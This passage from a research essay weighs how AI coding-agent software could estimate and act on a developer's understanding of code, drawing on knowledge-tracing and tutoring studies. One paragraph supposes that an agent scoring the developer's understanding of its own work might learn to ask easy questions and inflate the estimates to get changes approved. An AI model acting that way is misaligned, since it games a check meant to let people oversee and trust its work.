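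During the session, half the participants, chosen at random, would answer occasional questions. These would come at random times and cover randomly chosen components, and participants could not postpone them. The other half would get no questions. Comparing the two groups' results on the final test would show how much participants learned from the questions. Data from the group without questions would also show how well a model can estimate understanding from passive signals and ordinary messages alone.

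The software would have to save each estimate before the participant answered, so that the answer couldn't affect it. Tracing research has failed to keep answers out of the data used to predict them. One release of ASSISTments data recorded an answer that involved several skills as several rows with the same result, so the student's history could already contain the answer a model was predicting. Padi and colleagues found that only 283,105 of 459,208 rows were distinct answers. They cite earlier work in which removing the copies lowered DKT's AUC from about 0.86, the level Piech and colleagues had first reported, to between 0.73 and 0.75. An agent's log could create the same problem if it recorded a single approval once for every file the approval covered.

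The final test would have two parts. In the first, participants would predict how their own service behaves. The other questions in this part could reasonably follow those in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, which cover maintenance, summarising, tracing execution and structure. In the second, participants would work without the agent. Researchers would plant a fault in a copy of the service, report that customers were paying twice, and give participants half an hour to find the cause. A model that predicted answers to the questions during the session but not performance in this second part would have the same flaw as the Lisp tutor.

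Tracing would also have to beat simpler methods that use the same data:

| Simple method | What it would mean if it did as well as tracing |
|---|---|
| Background quiz score | General skill predicts the result, and the session adds little |
| Developer's own rating of each component | Software can just ask people what they understand |
| Time since the developer last reviewed the code | A reminder after a fixed interval would be enough |
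| Share of earlier questions answered correctly | The model of learning is unnecessary |
| One judgement by a language model that reads the log | There is no need to update an estimate after every action |

The quiz and the self-rating are strong baselines, since both were related to comprehension in Balepur and colleagues' study. If tracing raised the share of variation explained from that study's 0.40 to 0.50, a study of about 40 people would probably detect the improvement, but detecting a rise to 0.43 would take about 150 people. The tracing models should include logistic regression, since *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (2020) found that it performed best on four of nine datasets. DKT performed best on the other five and did better on large datasets.

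The main score should be log loss, which DKT minimises in training, because it penalises both poor separation and poor calibration. In the example with 100 developers, the calibrated version has an average loss of 0.61, and the version that gives everyone 0.50 has a loss of 0.69. The version with estimates that are too high has a loss of 1.06, which is worse than not separating the developers at all.

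Researchers would have to calculate these scores on people whose data they hadn't used for fitting. But Padi and colleagues note that testing on new students from the same period doesn't show how well a model will work for later students. This matters more for agents, because a better agent changes how much researchers can infer about the user from an approval or a correct result. Researchers also couldn't count on noticing such a change from individual questions. Yan and colleagues calculate that with about five answers per question in each period, the success rate would have to rise from 50% to 92% before a standard test detected it. The study should therefore include a second round some months later, with a newer agent.

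### The closest existing data

The largest collections of agent sessions available to researchers contain no test of what the user understood. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions in which agents, nearly all of them GitHub's Copilot, worked in the cloud on popular software projects. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 chat histories that developers published.

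| Data | Sessions | What it records | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentLogs* | 635,886 | Requests, agent actions and outcomes | None |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 20,574 | Prompts, agent replies and actions | None |
| *SWE-chat* | Almost 18,000 | Prompts, agent replies and actions | None |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54, half with an agent | Background quiz, prompts, agent actions and finished websites | 12 questions and an extension task |
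| Qiao and colleagues | 10 | Prompts, screen activity and test results | Graded explanations after each task |

The large collections could show how often developers correct an agent or return to old code, and so how much evidence a typical session offers, but they can't supply guess or slip rates for that evidence. SWE-chat also includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and *AgentLogs* warns that collecting logs this way favours successful work.

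Balepur and colleagues have released the data that comes closest to what a tracing model needs. Researchers could use it now to test whether prompts and reviewing habits predict comprehension better than the background quiz does. But it covers only 27 agent users, who worked for at most 50 minutes and answered no questions until they had finished, so researchers can't use it to check estimates of what those users understood while they were working. A longer study could build on *VibeJam*, the platform Balepur and colleagues adapted, and its question generator.

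## What happens when the estimate is acted on

A tutoring system responds to a low estimate of a student's understanding by setting another problem, which does the student little harm even if the estimate is wrong. When a developer is using an AI agent to build a working billing service, any response to a low estimate takes time from that work. Premise 5 is that the developer and the service still benefit overall.

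### What mastery practice achieved

In the Lisp experiment that Corbett and colleagues report, 56% of the students who practised to mastery reached 90% correct (14 of 25), compared with 24% of the other students (5 of 21). The mastery group did about three-quarters more practice. Both groups were small.

Those university students could take as long as they needed. High-school classes spent only 25 to 45 hours a year on the mathematics tutors and had to cover most of the course, so the tutor capped the number of problems in each section. Students who mastered every skill "graduated" to the next section, and those who reached the cap moved on anyway. At the group's main high school in Pittsburgh, an average of only 18% graduated from each section. The others could still have learned a lot, since one unmastered skill was enough to prevent graduation. If a section had ten skills and students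 mastered each with an independent probability of 0.84, about 18% would master all ten.

The evidence conflicts on whether moving students on early does harm. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) examined logs from a large randomised trial of the algebra tutor. Teachers who moved students ahead before they had mastered a section appear to have lowered those students' scores on the final test, although the effect varied widely between classrooms. These students were not chosen at random, so other differences may have contributed. Sales and Pane (2017) found that the tutor may have helped students more if it often promoted them without mastery. Those students differed from the rest in other ways, so the promotions may not be the reason.

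Too much practice, which *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* calls "over practice", is also a problem. It matters more for the developer than for a student, because it takes time away from the developer's work.

### What the software could do

If the estimate of the developer's understanding of the timeout handling is low, the software could show the developer the estimate, explain more, ask the developer to look at the code again, or hold back the change. The table lists the harm a wrong estimate could do with each action.

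| Action | If the estimate is too low | If the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Show the estimate | The developer rereads familiar code or stops trusting the display | A reassuring figure leads them to skip code they needed to read |
| Adjust the explanation | An expert gets a lecture on payment keys and starts skimming | The short version omits the fact they lacked |
| Ask for a review | They lose several minutes | A faulty change goes through unread |
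| Delay or block the step | Work stops, and other people may have to wait | The change goes through and seems to have passed a check |

Blocking can do harm beyond wasting time. If customers are already being charged twice and the developer has a one-line fix, software that withholds it until the developer answers a question about keys prolongs the double charges. A block makes more sense for steps that are hard to reverse, such as a migration, and the developer should be able to override it.

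### A threshold from the costs

Suppose that interrupting a developer who already understands a change costs 1, and that letting a developer approve a change they don't understand costs 9. If p is the estimate that the developer understands, interrupting has an expected cost of p, because the interruption is wasted only if they understand. Staying silent has an expected cost of 9(1 − p). The software should interrupt when silence costs more:

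9(1 − p) > p, which means p < 0.9

At an estimate of 0.80, silence costs 1.80 and an interruption 0.80, so the software should interrupt. At 0.95, silence costs 0.45 and an interruption 0.95, so it shouldn't. The general rule is:

Threshold = cost of an uninformed approval / (cost of an uninformed approval + cost of an unneeded interruption)

Each action therefore has its own threshold. If we score the harm of an unneeded sentence of explanation as 0.1 and the harm of an unneeded block as 5, the software could add the sentence whenever the estimate is below 0.99, which is almost every case, but block a step only when the estimate is below 0.64.

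The calculation assumes that the estimates are calibrated and that interrupting to explain always corrects the misunderstanding. If the explanation works only 60% of the time, it prevents 5.4 of the 9 units of harm, and the threshold for interrupting falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

A threshold of 0.9 is hard to use when the evidence is weak. If the estimate for a developer starts at 0.50, a correct answer to a four-option question raises it only to 0.78, and approvals barely change it. If all 30 components of the billing service start at 0.50, the software will interrupt the developer about every one, and half of those interruptions will be unneeded. A fixed rule that the developer must review everything would have the same result without any tracing. Tracing saves time only if the evidence can raise the estimates for some components above the threshold.

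### Showing people their own estimates

Showing developers the estimate lets them decide what to do about it. In tutoring research, a student model that students can see is called an *open learner model*. The skill meter in the Carnegie Mellon tutors is a simple example. Corbett and colleagues cite a classroom study in which students competed to fill their meters first.

Students can watch the meter without thinking about what they know. Long and Aleven (2011), in *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model*, surveyed 47 high-school students with at least three years' experience of the tutor. 28 looked at the meter after every problem, and 30 sometimes disagreed with it. For 35 students, the researchers picked one skill that the tutor rated above 0.6 and one that it rated below 0.4. The students rated their own mastery at 4.97 out of 7 for the higher-rated skill and 5.16 for the lower-rated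 one, which was not a statistically significant difference. The students may have judged themselves badly, the tutor may have been wrong, or the students may not have recognised the skills by name. Their teacher also found some of the names confusing, and wrote that students were "just concerned with getting their bars yellow".

In a later design, students rated themselves before they saw the bars. Long and Aleven (2013), in *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, tested it with 62 seventh-graders learning to solve equations. Among the 56 who finished, students with the display scored significantly higher on the final test (p = 0.031), but they had also started slightly ahead. If we weight the groups equally, students with and without the display improved by the same amount at solving equations, about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On conceptual questions,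 students with the display finished 0.12 ahead, but about half of that lead was there before they used the tutor.

*Enhancing Learning Outcomes through Self-Regulated Learning Support with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2017) combines that experiment with a larger one, with 302 students in total. In the larger experiment, the display had no overall effect. It helped only when students shared control over which problems to do next, perhaps because they could then act on what it showed them.

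A developer who sees "timeout handling: 0.35" would need a way to act on it, such as opening the retry code or running a simulated timeout. Asking the developer to rate their own understanding before showing the figure would give the software evidence unaffected by the figure.

### Working around the system

Some students get through a tutor without learning the material. They click every option until one is right, or request hints until the tutor gives the answer. Researchers call this *gaming the system*. According to *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, 10% to 40% of students do it at least some of the time, depending on the tutor.

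Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots. In 563 observations of 20 seconds each, they saw 24% of students gaming at least once, although gaming took up 3% of the time. Students who gamed more often tended to score lower on the final test (r = −0.38). Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time but was not significantly related to scores.

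The eight students who gamed the tutoring system most averaged 44% on the final test. All of them had known little at the start, so they are best compared with the 24 students who had known equally little but never gamed, who averaged 68%. With so few students, the gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The result suggests that the people whose understanding most needs checking may be the most likely to avoid the check, though it doesn't prove that gaming caused the lower scores.

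A developer with a deadline has a stronger motive than a student to game the estimate. If a high estimate unlocks the approval button, the developer can raise the estimate without understanding the change any better, by scrolling through the code slowly, copying the agent's explanation or asking another AI system for the answer.

Countermeasures against gaming can slow everyone down. Tutor designers have put delays between hints and removed the final hint that gives the answer. Baker and colleagues warn of an "arms race" in which students find new ways around each obstacle while the obstacles hinder students who use hints properly. The effect of supervision may not last. In *Gaming the System*, Baker recalls that students whom a teacher told to stop typically started again once the teacher walked away. Long and Aleven cite a study in which a graph that made gaming visible reduced it without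 significantly improving learning. The best protection for agent software may be to use the estimate to offer help instead of to grant permission, so that developers have little to gain by gaming it.

### How people react to being read

People may object to the inference itself, even if the software only offers help. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, had 16 people explore a public dashboard of data on fatal police encounters. An assistant called SpotMe tracked their screen, clicks and speech, and decided every 15 seconds whether to help, ask first or stay silent. Participants could then read its reasons for each decision.

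When one participant saw that SpotMe had treated their behaviour as a possible sign of confusion, they asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether it had used their time per click or cursor movements. Five of the 16 participants questioned how the assistant inferred their goals, state or needs from what it observed, although nearly everyone found the displayed information easy to understand. BKT has an advantage here because, unlike DKT, it lets the software show which answer lowered an estimate and by how much.

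Seven participants allowed the assistant to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent until they asked for help, and three said it depended on the situation. Nine let it keep observing everything, but four of those nine didn't want it to help without asking. One participant who chose silence made an exception for being "completely wrong", which fits a threshold for stepping in that depends on the harm. Participants made these choices after a 90-minute session on a researcher's computer, so the choices may not predict what people would accept from an employer every day.

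Some people also behaved differently because they were being observed. One participant highlighted text "on purpose" because they knew the assistant looked at their clicks. Software that had learned from ordinary highlighting could misread theirs, even though they weren't trying to deceive it.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants reviewed inferences a language model had made about them from their past conversations. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across 215 inferences, yet most found at least one distressing. They also worried about how others who later received the information would use it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) warns that people may feel more uncomfortable when an AI system's insights sound critical. Telling a developer "You don't understand the timeout handling" is a judgement that may be wrong. "The timeout handling changed at 3:10, and you haven't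 opened it since" gives the developer the same reason to look and is easy to verify.

### Who computes the estimate and who sees it

The agent that wrote the billing service already has the code, the log and the conversation, so it could compute the estimate most easily. But it would be helping to decide whether its own work gets approved. If its training rewards finished tasks, it may learn to ask easy questions and produce high estimates, because these get changes approved faster. A record of what the developer doesn't understand also shows which faults they are likely to miss. A separate program could keep the estimates and send the agent only a request, such as "explain what happens after a timeout", but then a second system would hold private data about the developer.

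An employer has a legitimate reason to know whether anyone understands the payment code. But if managers can see individual estimates, developers have a reason to hide what they don't know, and the software loses their admissions of ignorance, which are among its most informative evidence. The software could instead show the team only the chance that at least one member understands each component. Two developers who each have a 0.70 chance of understanding a component have a combined chance of 0.91 if their understanding is independent, but a lower one if both relied on the same summary by the agent. In a team of two, a combined figure also does little to protect either person's privacy.

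The law may restrict some of these uses. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, so an estimate based on answers about code probably falls outside the ban. Software that inferred frustration from a developer's face might fall within it, and whether confusion counts as an emotion is debatable. The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and the duties for such systems include human oversight and informing the workers. EU data protection law limits the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, so an employer couldn't freely rate developers' performance using estimates collected to help them.

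### Errors that fall on some people more than others

Acting on an estimate that is right on average can still disadvantage some people. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, simulated 200 slow learners, who had a 0.05 chance of learning a skill at each exercise, and 200 fast learners, who had a 0.3 chance. A tutor taught them 20 skills and stopped practice on each skill when its estimate reached 0.95. The table shows how the results depended on the model used to make the estimate.

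| Model | Skills learned, slow learners | Exercises, slow learners | Skills learned, fast learners | Exercises, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT fitted to slow learners | 98% | 493 | 100% | 184 |
| BKT fitted to fast learners | 64% | 289 | 97% | 121 |
| BKT fitted to both together | 95% | 467 | 100% | 170 |
| BKT that works out each learner's speed | 97% | 493 | 97% | 120 |

The model fitted to fast learners stopped too early for slow ones, who missed more than a third of the skills. The model fitted to slow learners gave fast ones about 50% more exercises than they needed. The last model began with equal odds that a learner was slow or fast and revised them after each answer. It came close to the best result for both groups, but it had at least a hundred answers from each learner, far more than a developer would give in a session.

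Checking that a model predicts equally well for each group doesn't rule out this problem. In another simulation, Tschiatschek and colleagues tested one model that had an AUC of 0.67 for both groups, but a tutor using it taught one group 29% of the skills and the other 75%. With a separate, correct model for each group, the AUCs were unequal (0.74 and 0.67), but the tutor taught both groups about 96% of the skills.

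Agent software fitted mostly to data from experienced developers could overestimate what novices learn from a short summary and stop explaining too soon. Researchers would therefore have to compare how many novices and experienced developers still misunderstood the code after the software stopped explaining it.

### When understanding may not be needed

The strongest argument against acting on the estimate is that the developer may not need to understand the code. Programmers already rely on compilers and libraries whose code they have never read. A test can simulate a timeout and count the charges, which is more reliable than asking a person to predict whether the timeout leads to a double charge. Money spent on estimating understanding might prevent more harm if it were spent on better tests.

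The threshold calculation supports this argument. If independent checks catch nine in ten of the faults that an uninformed developer would let through, the expected harm of an uninformed approval falls from 9 to 0.9, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.47. The agent then doesn't need to interrupt the developer about a component estimated at 0.50 unless there is evidence of a problem. Some easily collected signals are strong enough to justify an interruption. In the earlier examples, a three-second approval lowered the estimate to 0.09, and an admission of ignorance lowered it to 0.14.

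Understanding also prevents only some faults. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found only about 22 percentage points more of the planted errors in their own code than in code they had never seen. If the original cost of 9 assumed that informed developers catch every fault and uninformed ones catch none, a gap of this size would reduce that cost to about 1.9 and the threshold to 0.66, even without better tests. But the participants knew there were errors to find, and a developer approving a routine change might not look for any.

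Checks protect the service only if they don't miss the same faults as the agent. Suppose the agent misses 40% of its own faults and a second agent reviewing the code also misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 16% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, for example because both assume that the payment provider always replies, the figure stays near 40%. Tests written by the first agent can have the same gap. In the billing example, the simulated provider always replies.

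Somebody also has to decide what result a test should expect. If the provider doesn't reply for an hour, the service could keep the order open, cancel it or ask the customer to pay another way. Each option can pass a test written to expect it, so the developer has to understand the options well enough to choose between them, even if they never read the code that carries out the choice.
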